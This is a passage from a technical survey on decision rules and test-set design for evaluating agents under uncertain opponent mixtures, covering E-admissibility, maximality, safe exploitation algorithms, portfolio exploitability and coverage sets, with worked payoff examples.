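Allowing random mixes of options closes this gap. Once the fair coin toss between A and D counts as an option, maximality removes C as well. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when all random mixes are available, which extends Pearce's theorem from the full range of opponent mixtures to a smaller set. They also agree when there are only two options.

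The choice of rule matters more for an agent that cannot randomise. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and the agent chooses among six options. One pays 2.35 however the coin lands, and the payoffs of the others depend on the toss. E-admissibility discards the fixed option because it is not the best choice at any probability in the range, yet it has the highest guaranteed expected payoff of the six, so an evaluator who cares about the worst case would want to keep it. If the agent can randomise, that reason for keeping it disappears, because choosing between two of the other options with probabilities of 20% and 80% pays 2.4 on average whichever way the coin lands.

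Bounds on the probability of heads can rule out options that dominance cannot. In the same example, one option pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, while another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Neither dominates the other, but the first has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of heads is above 75%. The bounds exclude that, so maximality discards the first option.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives one set of conditions that uniquely characterises E-admissibility and another that uniquely characterises maximality, so axioms do not settle which rule is right. An evaluator who will wait for better information about p and then pick one policy by its expected score loses nothing by using E-admissibility. Maximality is the better rule for an evaluator who must commit now, without randomising, and wants a guarantee.

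Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter, because it takes little computation and anything it removes would also fail the other two tests. For n policies, Troffaes counts 2n linear programs for interval dominance and n² − n for maximality, or 200 and 9,900 for 100 policies. E-admissibility needs only n programs, though each has more constraints. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) describes further shortcuts for maximality, such as leaving a policy out of all later comparisons once it has failed one. However, interval dominance does not work with dynamic programming, the standard method of solving multi-step decision problems backwards from the last step.

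All three rules leave the same number of policies or fewer as the set of mixtures shrinks. They also assume that the mixture does not depend on which policy the agent uses.

### Opponents who reason about the agent

If opponents think about what the agent will do, a restriction on the mixture is also an assumption about their reasoning. *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) studies Δ-rationalizability, a form of iterated elimination in which Δ is an explicit set of beliefs that the players may hold. A strategy survives a round only if it is a best response to some belief that is in Δ and gives no weight to strategies eliminated earlier. In a game with simultaneous moves and known payoffs, the agent's first round is the E-admissibility test, with the evaluator's set of mixtures as Δ.

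The later rounds require players to hold the same beliefs about rationality as in ordinary iterated elimination, and also to believe that everyone's beliefs satisfy the restrictions. *A Note on Rationalizability and Restrictions on Beliefs* (Cappelletti, 2011) characterises the surviving strategies by a new form of iterated dominance that takes the restrictions into account.

These rounds can show that the restriction conflicts with the assumption that the opponent is rational. In the zero-sum version of the running example, with p between 0.7 and 0.9, the first round leaves the agent with only A. An opponent who expects A will choose Y, which holds the agent to 0, so the second round eliminates X. But the restriction still requires the agent to believe that X has a probability of at least 0.7. By the third round, no belief satisfies both requirements and nothing survives. The range may be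 accurate for customers who ignore the agent's policy, but it cannot describe rational adversaries who know that the agent will play A.

Assuming too much about opponents' reasoning can be just as harmful. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) discusses the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical damaged luggage. If the claims are equal, both travellers receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, with a $2 bonus for the person who made it and a $2 penalty for the other. As in the beauty contest from the previous section, each round of elimination (here by weak dominance) removes the highest remaining number, until only $2 is left.

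Halpern and Pass cite an experiment by Becker, Carter and Naeve, who invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies. Of the 45 people who submitted a single claim, 38 claimed $90 or more and only three claimed $2. Against all the submitted strategies, a claim of $97 did best, averaging $85.09, and a claim of $2 did worst, averaging $3.92.

An evaluator could have avoided this mistake with very little knowledge of the mixture. Against anyone who claims at least $90, a claim of $97 earns at least $88 and a claim of $2 earns $4, a difference of at least $84. Against anyone who claims less than $90, the $97 claim earns at most $3 less than the $2 claim. So $97 is better on average whenever more than about 3.5% of opponents claim at least $90. An evaluator could be badly wrong about the pool of game theorists and still be right to discard $2, the only claim that survives iterated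 elimination.

### How wrong the estimate can be

The evaluator can start from a single estimate of the mixture instead of a range, and work out how large an error in it would reverse the ranking of two policies. The size of that error depends on how far ahead one policy is and how much the difference between them varies across opponents.

Let d(j) be A's score minus D's against opponent j. In the running example, d is 1.5 against X and −2.5 against Y. At an estimated mixture q, A's lead is the weighted average

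m = q(1)·d(1) + … + q(n)·d(n).

The natural measure of error here is total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move between opponents to turn the estimated mixture into the true one. (It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.) Moving an amount t of probability hurts A most when it leaves the opponent with the largest d and goes to the one with the smallest. If s is the spread, the largest d minus the smallest, the lead falls by at most t·s. A therefore stays ahead as long as

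t < m/s.

The ratio m/s is the robustness radius. At p = 0.7, A scores 2.8 and D scores 2.5, so m is 0.3. The spread s is 1.5 − (−2.5) = 4, so the radius is 0.3/4 = 0.075. D overtakes A when p falls below 0.7 − 0.075 = 0.625.

With several rivals, the smallest radius counts, and it need not belong to the rival with the smallest lead to overcome:

| Rival of A at p = 0.7 | A's lead | Spread | Radius |
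|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| D | 0.3 | 4 | 0.075 |

A's lead over B is much larger than its lead over C, but less secure. B is strong against Y, where A is weak, so each encounter with Y instead of X reduces A's lead over B by 8 points. C, like A, scores higher against X than against Y, so the ranking of A and C is less sensitive to p.

With two opponents, the radius is exact for shifts in the harmful direction. With more opponents, it may be too cautious, because the estimated mixture may contain too little of A's most favourable opponent for the worst shift to be possible. Just outside the radius, the loss from an error is small. The loss relative to a rival is at most t·s − m, so if p is 0.6 rather than 0.7, keeping A instead of D loses 0.1.

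A radius calculated from the table covers only the opponents in the table. Adding opponent Z from the previous section, against which A scores 0 and C scores 3, reduces A's radius against C from 0.37 to 0.14. An evaluator who knows the limits of the scoring scale can get some protection against unlisted opponents. If every score must lie between 0 and 4, the worst possible unlisted opponent gives A a score of 0 and D a score of 4, so the spread for the comparison with D becomes 1.5 − (−4) = 5.5. A's lead of 0.3 then survives any shift below about 0.055, including a shift towards unlisted opponents.

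### Using a prediction with a cap on the loss

An agent need not choose between trusting an estimate completely and ignoring it. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its expected score against any opponent is at most ε below the safety value, the score that the agent can guarantee itself. The agent then picks the ε-safe strategy that does best against its prediction. (Epsilon-dominance compares a policy with its replacement, whereas ε here is a distance from the guaranteed score.)

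In the running example, the safety value is 2.5. If ε is 0.5 and the prediction is p = 0.7, the agent should play A with probability 0.2 and D otherwise. It scores 2.8 against X and 2 against Y, so its expected score is 2.56 if the prediction is right. Always playing A would raise the expected score to 2.8, but the agent could then fall 2.5 below the safety value instead of 0.5.

A fixed ε has an obvious drawback: an opponent who finds the weakness can exploit it in every round. McCracken and Bowling's Safe Policy Selection algorithm therefore treats ε as an allowance that changes during play. It starts at β, the gap between the safety value and the lowest possible payoff. After each round the agent adds whatever it earned above the safety value, or subtracts the shortfall, and then adds a small top-up, which is β/2 for the second round, β/3 for the third and so on. The agent can never lose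 more than its current allowance, so its total shortfall after T rounds is at most

β·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T).

This sum grows so slowly that the average shortfall per round tends to zero. With the running example's β of 2.5, an agent would fall short by at most about 19 points over 1,000 encounters, compared with the 2,500 points D guarantees.

McCracken and Bowling tested the algorithm on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, all of which try to predict their opponents. They added the algorithm to one program at a time and ran 50 round-robin tournaments for each, leaving its rivals unchanged. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher, and none scored significantly lower. The winner, Iocaine Powder, scored 4,116 points instead of 4,123, while the weakest program went from −19,674 to 101. Random play, the safe strategy in this game, had come 20th of 25 in the original field.

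McCracken and Bowling compare Safe Policy Selection to insurance, because an agent with good predictions gives up a little and one with bad predictions avoids a large loss. Sometimes the agent with good predictions gives up much more. One program's winnings against a particular weak opponent fell from 803 to 279, apparently because slightly different play triggered a different response. Safe Policy Selection also isn't guaranteed to do as well as the underlying predictor. Hedge, an older algorithm that switches between the safe strategy and the predictor, is guaranteed to do so in the long run, but in the same tournaments it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs.

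Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, object that Safe Policy Selection guarantees the safety value only in the limit, but real matches are finite. They build on later algorithms by Ganzfried and Sandholm that risk only what the opponent has already given away through "gifts", moves that are not best responses to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. These algorithms guarantee safety in matches of any length, but some games contain no gifts. The running example has none, because D scores 2.5 against both X and Y, so an agent that insisted on strict safety would always play D. For large games in which only an approximate equilibrium is available, Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case score of the strategy the agent already has.

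Outside zero-sum games, guarding against the worst case can be needlessly pessimistic, because an opponent pursuing its own interests may have no reason to hurt the agent. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini (2017) assume that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with probability w and otherwise plays its best response to the agent's strategy. A separate parameter, r, limits how far the agent's score may fall below the safety value in the worst case.

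An example is a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves give both players a bonus and others give both a penalty. The prediction is that the opponent will play Rock. With a loose safety limit and w below 0.6, the method mixes two moves and earns 0.7 against either the predicted opponent or a best-responding one. Above 0.6, it switches to the single move that beats Rock by the most, which earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and −0.5 if the opponent best-responds. The two choices have equal expected payoffs at w = 0.6, because switching gains 0.8 with probability 0.6 and loses 1.2 with probability 0.4.

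In Damer and Gini's experiments, the agent learned w from play and set r as Safe Policy Selection does. In the five-move game, it took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a best-responding opponent and then earned more than Safe Policy Selection alone. But when an opponent behaved predictably for 50 rounds and then turned on the agent, its safeguards adjusted slowly because it had built up a large allowance and high confidence in its prediction. A patient attacker could do the same deliberately. The safety limit is also useless if the opponent has a move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does, because every strategy then has the same worst case.

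*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) examines how good any such compromise can be. The agent has a belief about the opponent's "type", meaning its strategy, and the belief may be wrong. The paper defines a policy's missed opportunity as its largest regret when the belief is correct, and its risk as its largest regret when the belief may be wrong.

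Their first example is matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1. An agent that plays its best response to the belief with probability λ, and the safe coin toss otherwise, misses an opportunity of 1 − λ and runs a risk of 1 + λ. No strategy has a lower risk without missing a larger opportunity. If the agent believes that the opponent will certainly play tails, it must play heads with probability at most (1 − λ)/2 to miss no more than 1 − λ. Its regret is then at least 1 + λ if the opponent plays heads.

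The same calculation for the running example, with D as the safe policy, gives a missed opportunity of 1.5 − 1.5λ and a risk of 1.5 + 2.5λ. With full trust in the belief (λ = 1), the missed opportunity is 0, but the loss can reach 4 if the agent plays B against X or A against Y. Ignoring the belief (λ = 0) limits both figures to 1.5.

For general games, Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on risk that falls as the hypothesised strategies become more alike. They measure distance between strategies by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. A credal set can reduce the risk by limiting the range of p. If p is known to lie between 0.7 and 0.9, the agent can act on any estimate in that range without risk, because A is always the best response. If p is known to lie between 0.55 and 0.75, choosing wrongly between A and D loses at most 0.5.

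### Whether the set is just another guess

Someone who cannot give a value for p may be no better at giving bounds for it. A range from 0.7 to 0.9 could then be as much a guess as a single estimate, and eliminating a strategy because of it would look more certain than it is. Li and colleagues list several ways in which beliefs about opponents go wrong: the data come from a different setting, the opponents change their behaviour, or the hypothesised types do not match the real ones. Any of these can make a range miss the true value, just as it can make a single estimate wrong.

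But the alternatives involve guesses too. A single estimate is a range of zero width, and a benchmark that weights all its opponents equally is using such an estimate. Even letting p run from 0 to 1 assumes that X and Y are the only opponents. Battigalli and Siniscalchi make a similar point about economic models, which usually describe players by a small number of types. In most applications, each kind of private information is paired with exactly one set of beliefs, so everyone knows what an uninformed player believes. Few modellers intend this assumption, and it can be hard to spot. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prefer to state restrictions on beliefs openly and work out what follows from those alone.

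An explicit range also makes a claim that evidence can contradict. If p is at least 0.7, the chance of meeting X in 25 or fewer of 50 independent encounters is well under 1%, so a log with that result would be strong grounds for widening the range. The robustness radius indicates how much evidence the decision needs. To estimate p near 0.7 with a standard error of half the radius of 0.075, an evaluator needs about 150 encounters in which it is clear who the opponent was. (Field records of attackers rarely meet this condition.)

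The harder problem is that the evidence may depend on the policy in use when it was collected. Suppose an evaluator observes p = 0.7 while the agent is playing D in the zero-sum version of the game, concludes that A is better, and deploys it. Opponents who notice the change have an incentive to switch to Y. If they switch, the agent's score falls from 2.5 towards 0, even though the original range was accurate and passed its test. If opponents can react, the evaluator needs to check the range again after changing the policy, and until then should cap the loss or keep D.

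## Theory: which opponents can be left out of the test set

Each opponent in a test set requires another batch of runs for every policy under test, so evaluators have as much reason to cut columns (opponents) from the payoff table as rows (policies). Cutting columns is riskier, as the running example showed, and an evaluator who omits opponents needs to know how much the agent can lose against them.

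Designers of game-playing programs face the same problem. A poker program can't plan for everything the other player might do, so it plans against a short list of representative strategies, called a portfolio. Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games*, measure the quality of such a list in three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the game in which the agent keeps all its policies but the opponent may use only the portfolio.
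2. Fix the agent's strategy from that equilibrium and let the opponent choose its best response from the full set.
3. Subtract the agent's score from the value of the full game.

A portfolio's exploitability is the amount the agent loses by preparing only for that portfolio. In the running example, an agent that prepares only for X plays A, and the opponent answers with Y, so the exploitability is 2.5. A portfolio that contains only Y has the same exploitability.

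A portfolio may also contain opponents that randomise. Against a single opponent that plays X and Y with equal probability, D is the only best response, so the exploitability is zero. If the opponent plays X with probability 0.625, A and D tie. An agent that picks D loses nothing, while one that picks A loses 2.5. Drabent and colleagues call the loss from the worst choice among tied strategies the pessimistic exploitability. They also report the loss under Regret Matching+, a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm that settles on one of the tied strategies.

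### A test set made of equilibrium strategies

The strategies that the opponent uses at equilibrium are not always an adequate test set. This table from Drabent and colleagues, with labels added, gives an example. The cells are the agent's scores, and δ is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | δ | 0.5 |
| Centre | δ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

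The value of this game is 0.5. The opponent's only equilibrium strategy is Right, because if it plays Left or Middle with any positive probability, the agent can earn more than 0.5 from Top or Centre.

If the test set contains only Right, all three rows score 0.5, so the results don't distinguish them. An agent that chooses Bottom scores 0 against Left or Middle. It loses 0.5, half the payoff range.

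Top and Centre each weakly dominate Bottom, but only because of their scores against Left and Middle. Once those columns are removed, Bottom scores as well as the other rows. The opponent never plays Left or Middle at equilibrium because the agent is prepared to counter them, but an agent trained only against Right has no incentive to learn how.

Deleting the weakly dominated row first hardly helps. Top and Centre still tie against Right, and an agent that always plays Top scores only δ against Middle. An even mix of Top and Centre protects the agent, and it will find that mix if the test set consists of Left and Middle. The mix also scores 0.5 against Right, so this pair has an exploitability of zero. Left and Middle are therefore the best pair of opponents to keep, although the equilibrium rule would keep only Right.

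The size of the loss depends partly on how the agent breaks ties. If it plays the three rows with equal probability, it scores about a third against Left and loses only about a sixth. Adding copies of Bottom to the table raises the loss back towards a half. The double oracle method, which builds a test set by repeatedly adding best responses, stops when it has found an equilibrium, so it can return the same bad test set.

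### Adding opponents one at a time

An evaluator might instead start with a few opponents and add more until the budget runs out. Drabent and colleagues prove that adding an opponent may not help. The following table shows the same effect with rounder numbers than theirs. An agent can guard its email or its web browsing, and attacks on each may be weak or strong.

| | Weak email attack | Weak web attack | Strong email attack | Strong web attack |
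|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard email | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guard web | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The value of the full game is 0.5. An agent prepared for the two weak attacks divides its effort equally, which also guarantees it 0.5 against the strong ones, so the portfolio has an exploitability of 0. If the strong email attack is added, it becomes the most serious threat in the test set, so the agent always guards email and scores 0 against the strong web attack. Adding the strong web attack instead has the same effect with email and web swapped. Either addition raises the exploitability to 0.5.

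In the original example, the loss rises to 1, which is small relative to the payoff range of 102. (Drabent and colleagues give the starting loss as zero, but it is about 0.05 with their payoffs.) In the table with rounder numbers, the loss reaches a quarter of the range.

In some games, no small test set is enough. Suppose there are 100 policies and 100 opponents, and each opponent takes one point from the policy with the same number and nothing from the others. The agent's best strategy is to choose a policy at random, for an average score of −0.01. If the evaluator tests only 99 of the opponents, one policy loses no points in the test. An agent that adopts that policy loses a full point to the untested opponent, so the exploitability is 0.99, the same as for a test with only one opponent.

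Using opponents that randomise can reduce a portfolio's pessimistic exploitability, but only to a point. In a game of this kind with n opponents, Drabent and colleagues prove that a portfolio of k opponents, whether or not they randomise, has a pessimistic exploitability of at least (n − k)/(nk). For a portfolio of 10 opponents out of 100, this lower bound is 0.09.

A small change to the game can remove the difficulty. Suppose the agent gains a policy that none of the 100 opponents can hurt, and the opponent gains a strategy against which that policy scores 1 and the agent's other policies score 0. Testing against this new strategy alone leads the agent to choose the safe policy, which has no exploitability. The number of opponents is therefore a poor guide to how many of them an evaluator must test.

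Finding the best portfolio of a given size is NP-hard. The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a collection together contain every element. In the corresponding game, the sets are opponents, the elements are policies, and each opponent catches the policies in its set. If no opponent in the portfolio catches a particular policy, the agent adopts that policy and is caught by an omitted opponent. Even deciding whether some portfolio of k out of n opponents has an exploitability below 1/(2n) is as hard as solving set cover.

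### A guarantee from epsilon-dominance

Epsilon-dominance gives a bound for columns similar to the one for rows. Lower agent scores are better for the opponent, so an omitted opponent is epsilon-dominated if there is some mix of portfolio opponents against which every policy scores at most epsilon higher than it does against the omitted opponent. If every omitted opponent is epsilon-dominated, the portfolio's pessimistic exploitability is at most epsilon.

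The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent prepared for the portfolio can guarantee a score of v against any mix of its members. If an omitted opponent could hold the agent below v − epsilon, its stand-in in the portfolio could hold the agent below v, which contradicts the guarantee. Removing opponents never lowers the value of the game, so v is at least the value of the full game, and the agent loses at most epsilon relative to that value.

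In the table with Left, Middle and Right, an even mix of Left and Middle can stand in for Right with an epsilon of δ/2. If the evaluator keeps only Right, epsilon is 0.5. An evaluator using the bound would therefore correctly drop Right.

By the same argument, any policy's lowest score against the full set is at most epsilon below its lowest score against the portfolio, even if nobody has optimised the policy against the portfolio. Zero exploitability does not guarantee this. The coin-tossing mix of X and Y has zero exploitability because it leads the agent to D, but A scores 2 against the mix and 0 against Y. An evaluator measuring an existing agent's worst case should therefore rely on the epsilon-dominance bound.

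To find the k opponents with the smallest epsilon, Drabent and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let b(h) be 1 if the portfolio contains opponent h and 0 otherwise, and let w(j, h) be the weight of opponent h in the stand-in for opponent j. With m opponents, the program is:

minimise e, subject to

b(1) + … + b(m) = k,

w(j, 1) + … + w(j, m) = 1 for every opponent j,

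0 ≤ w(j, h) ≤ b(h) for every j and h,

w(j, 1)·u(i, 1) + … + w(j, m)·u(i, m) ≤ u(i, j) + e for every policy i and opponent j.

The third line keeps omitted opponents out of the stand-ins. The last line limits how much easier a stand-in may be than the opponent it replaces.

Another version builds the portfolio from strategies that randomize between moves. Rock-paper-scissors shows why that can help. If the test set contains only rock and paper, the agent plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors otherwise, and an opponent that always plays scissors wins two thirds of a point per round on average. If the test set instead contains an equal mix of rock and paper and an equal mix of paper and scissors, the agent loses at most a third of a point per round on average.

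### How the selection methods compare

Drabent and colleagues first tried the program for pure strategies on 100 random games, where the actual exploitability was on average less than half the bound. On random games with 25 actions per player, both programs found smaller values of epsilon than a greedy method adapted from Cheng and Wellman, and the difference was greatest for small portfolios.

They then compared several methods on small versions of known games. In Blotto, players divide coins among three fields and try to win more fields than their opponent. In Goofspiel, they bid for point cards with cards from their hands. The table gives the exploitability of portfolios of two opponents, with Regret Matching+ choosing the agent's strategy:

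| Selection method | Blotto, 6 coins | Kuhn poker, bet of 2 | Goofspiel, 3 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Clusters of gradients | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Random mixed strategies | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Epsilon-dominance, pure strategies | 0.75 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Epsilon-dominance, mixed strategies | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Best pure pair, by exhaustive search | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The clustering method collects the directions in which a learning algorithm changes its strategy, groups them, and uses one direction from each group to alter an approximate equilibrium strategy. It does badly in Blotto, barely improving on random strategies. In Goofspiel, random strategies are already perfect, so the method cannot improve on them.

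The Blotto results also confirm that a larger test set can be worse. The double oracle method's exploitability rose from 0.33 with one opponent to 0.67 with two and 0.88 with three.

The program for mixed strategies has the best record of the practical methods in this table, but it isn't reliable either. With seven coins and three opponents, its exploitability is 0.55, compared with 0.15 for the best three pure strategies, possibly because it represents each opponent with a single member of the portfolio and can't combine several. With eight coins and pessimistic tie-breaking, both programs have an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, at every size up to three, although one set of three pure strategies has an exploitability of 0.33.

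All these games are tiny by the standards of agent evaluation, yet an exhaustive search for the best three opponents in Kuhn poker took more than 15 hours. Drabent and colleagues present their programs as a benchmark for faster heuristics because the programs do not scale to the large games where portfolios matter most.

### Minimum coverage sets

When the opponents are partners who share the agent's goal, the danger is that the agent meets a partner whose conventions it has never learned, rather than an adversary that exploits its weaknesses. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) approach this problem by asking which responses an agent needs for ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with partners it has not trained with.

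A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner. A minimum coverage set is one that stops being a coverage set if any member is removed. When best responses tie, there can be several minimum coverage sets, possibly of different sizes. The evaluator can choose one partner for each member of a minimum coverage set and leave out the rest.

If the partners in the running example are X, Y and any random mixture of the two, then A, B and D form a minimum coverage set. To decide whether C belongs, the evaluator looks for a partner with whom C does at least as well as every other policy in the set. Rahman and colleagues call this a feasibility problem. No such partner exists, because C is not a best response at any p, so the evaluator can remove C.

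This is Pearce's criterion applied to partners. Like the original, it does not exclude policies that only tie for best, so the weakly dominated policy E would pass. The feasibility test may therefore leave some redundant policies in the set, although any policy that fails it is unnecessary.

A coverage set is useful only if the agent can tell which response its partner needs. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it can't. Two agents each pick one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. The agent must choose before it can tell which partner it has, so every policy does worse than the best response with at least one of them.

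The 100-opponent game shows how this approach differs from a portfolio's. If the agent can recognise each opponent and the opponents do not randomise, two policies are enough for all 100, because each opponent hurts at most one of them. A test set needs only two opponents to teach those policies. But against an adversary who moves after seeing the agent's strategy, the same test set has an exploitability of 0.99.

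### L-BRDiv

The feasibility test must start from a finite coverage set. When states and actions are finite, the set of all deterministic policies qualifies, but it is usually far too large to check. L-BRDiv, the algorithm of Rahman and colleagues, therefore learns a chosen number of pairs directly, each with one agent policy and one partner.

The method maximises the total return of the pairs subject to two conditions. With each partner, the intended agent policy must outscore every other agent policy by at least a small margin. With each agent policy, the intended partner must outscore every other partner by at least the same margin. The margin rules out duplicates, because two identical policies cannot outscore each other. A separate penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, enforces each condition, growing while the policies violate it and shrinking once they satisfy it.

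Two earlier algorithms, BRDiv and LIPO, also reward high returns within pairs and low returns between them, but they use one fixed weight α for the trade-off. Rahman and colleagues show how this can fail. In their Weighted Cooperative Reaching task, two agents walk to the corners of a grid and earn a reward that depends on where they end up:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
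| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A good set of partners includes one for each of the four corners. LIPO gives that set a score of 36 − 48α. It gives a set with two partners for corner A and two for corner B a score of 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. BRDiv also scores the set with duplicates higher, so tuning cannot make either algorithm choose partners for all four corners.

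The experiments used this task and three others: a repeated game with three actions, a version of the corner task in which all corners pay the same, and Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect three objects together. For each task and algorithm, Rahman and colleagues generated partners, trained an agent with them, and tested it with 6 to 15 hand-written partners it had not seen. They repeated the whole process with four random seeds.

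L-BRDiv produced significantly higher returns in three of the four tasks. BRDiv was slightly ahead in the corner task with equal rewards, where all three algorithms found every member of the coverage set. In the repeated game, L-BRDiv consistently found all three members while the others found two. In the weighted corner task, only L-BRDiv found all four. In foraging, the objects can be collected in six different orders, and L-BRDiv found five of them with three seeds and four with the remaining seed.

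These tasks are simple enough that the researchers knew the size of each coverage set, and they set the number of pairs to match it (three, four, four and six). An evaluator with an unfamiliar task would have to guess this number, and a guess that is too low would leave out some responses however well the algorithm works.

### Selecting test partners by their best responses

L-BRDiv generates partners for training, and *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to choosing test partners. It first trains candidate partners with different preferences, such as a cook in the game Overcooked who likes handling certain ingredients, and trains a best response to each. It describes each best response by how often various events occur when it plays, then chooses the subset of partners whose best responses differ most.

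The measure of the variety of the responses is the determinant of a similarity matrix, which is zero if two responses have identical event counts. Choosing partners by the variety of their own behaviour works less well, because partners who behave differently may need the same response.

To check the resulting test set, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used it to rank five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens and compared the rankings with those from human players. In one kitchen, the new test set had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the human players, while partners trained to imitate humans reached 0.60 and partners trained by self-play reached 0.10. In the other kitchen, the new test set and the imitation-trained partners both reached 0.90, and the self-play partners reached 0.70. With only five methods, swapping two adjacent methods changes the correlation by 0.1, so the new test set's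 advantage is clear only in the first kitchen.

The method is still in use. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses it to reduce 24 candidates in one environment and 60 in another to 12 test partners per layout.

Newer results give less support to any single way of generating partners. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library that includes L-BRDiv, compared its algorithms under controlled computing budgets and found none consistently best. It also found that training a new agent from scratch with one partner often underestimates the best return possible with that partner. This is a problem for every method in this family because a poor estimate of the best response can make two partners look different when they need the same response, or alike when they need different ones.

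### Same response, different failures

Suppose the running example has another partner, Y′. As with Y, the best response is B.

| Policy | X | Y | Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Y and Y′ are interchangeable for an agent that recognises its partner and then picks a policy, because either one is enough to show that the agent needs B. But a fixed agent that always plays A falls 4 points short of the best response with Y and only 1 point short with Y′, so an evaluator who drops Y as a duplicate will miss A's worst failure. Similarly, one defence may stop two entries in an attack taxonomy, but an agent without that defence may lose far more to one than to the other.

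Even for choosing a policy, Y and Y′ are interchangeable only if the agent can recognise its partner. If it must commit to a policy in advance and expects X half the time, the best policy is D when the other partner is Y (it averages 2.5, against 2 for A), but A when the other partner is Y′ (3.5, against 3 for D). Replacing Y with Y′ is guaranteed to leave every such choice unchanged only if their columns differ by a constant, which keeps the gaps between policies the same.

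*ZSC-Eval* partly allows for differences in severity. For each selected partner, it adds an earlier, less skilled version that earns about half as much with the same best-response agent. Testing with both skill levels showed that the training methods did worse, relative to the best response, with the more skilled half of the partners than with the less skilled half.

Averages can hide the same kind of failure. In two of the six tasks in *ROTATE*, the older method CoMeDi had an average return similar to the new algorithm's. CoMeDi's average depended on high returns with one type of partner, while the new algorithm's improvements were spread more evenly.

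Removing duplicates also changes the weights in an average. If ten partners need B and one needs A, an equal-weight average gives the partner that needs A a weight of 1/11. Pruning to one partner of each kind raises that weight to 1/2. Equal weights are common practice, according to *JaxAHT*, and *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that researchers often neglect the probability of meeting each partner. An evaluator who prunes a test set should therefore transfer each omitted partner's weight to the partner kept in its place. This preserves the share of encounters that call for each response, but the average score is still wrong if the same mistake lowers the score by different amounts with the two partners.

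## Simulation: discarding policies on estimated payoffs

The elimination methods described so far start from a finished payoff table. Empirical game-theoretic analysis builds the table with a simulator, a program that plays one policy against another and returns a score that varies from run to run. The evaluator works in a loop:

1. Choose a few policies for the agent and a few for its opponents.
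2. Simulate every match-up many times.
3. Enter the average score of each match-up in the table.
4. Solve the table, usually for a Nash equilibrium.
5. Search outside the table for a policy that beats the solution.
6. Add that policy, simulate its match-ups, and return to step 4.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the first four steps with an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. A policy is the fraction that a bidder offers of the value the next good would add to its winnings. They simulated each distinct combination of three policies 10,000 times. The columns show what the two rivals bid:

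| Agent bids | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

Bids of 0.3 and 0.5 both strictly dominate 0.7, by at least 6 points in every column. If the rivals avoid 0.7 for the same reason, three columns can be removed. In each remaining column 0.3 beats 0.5, so 0.5 can be discarded too, leaving only 0.3.

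The second elimination holds only for three bidders. With five bidders, an agent whose four rivals all bid 0.3 earns more from bidding 0.5 (39.2) than from bidding 0.3 (37.6). An evaluator who changes the number of bidders therefore needs a new table.

### Searching for policies to add

The double oracle method from the previous section (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) carries out step 5 by computing each side's best response to the other side's current equilibrium strategy. It stops if neither response improves on the equilibrium. If the best responses are exact, it ends at an equilibrium of the full game, even if the table contains only a small part of that game.

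This is not enough for an evaluator who doesn't know the opponent mixture. Suppose that in the running example the table begins with D for the agent and X for the opponent. The best response to X is A, and the opponent's best response to A is Y, so both enter the table. One equilibrium of this table pairs D with an even mixture of X and Y, as in the full game, so the loop may stop there. It has found the score the agent can guarantee itself, but it has never generated B. If the agent then meets Y in 80% of encounters, D scores 2.5, while B would have scored 3.2.

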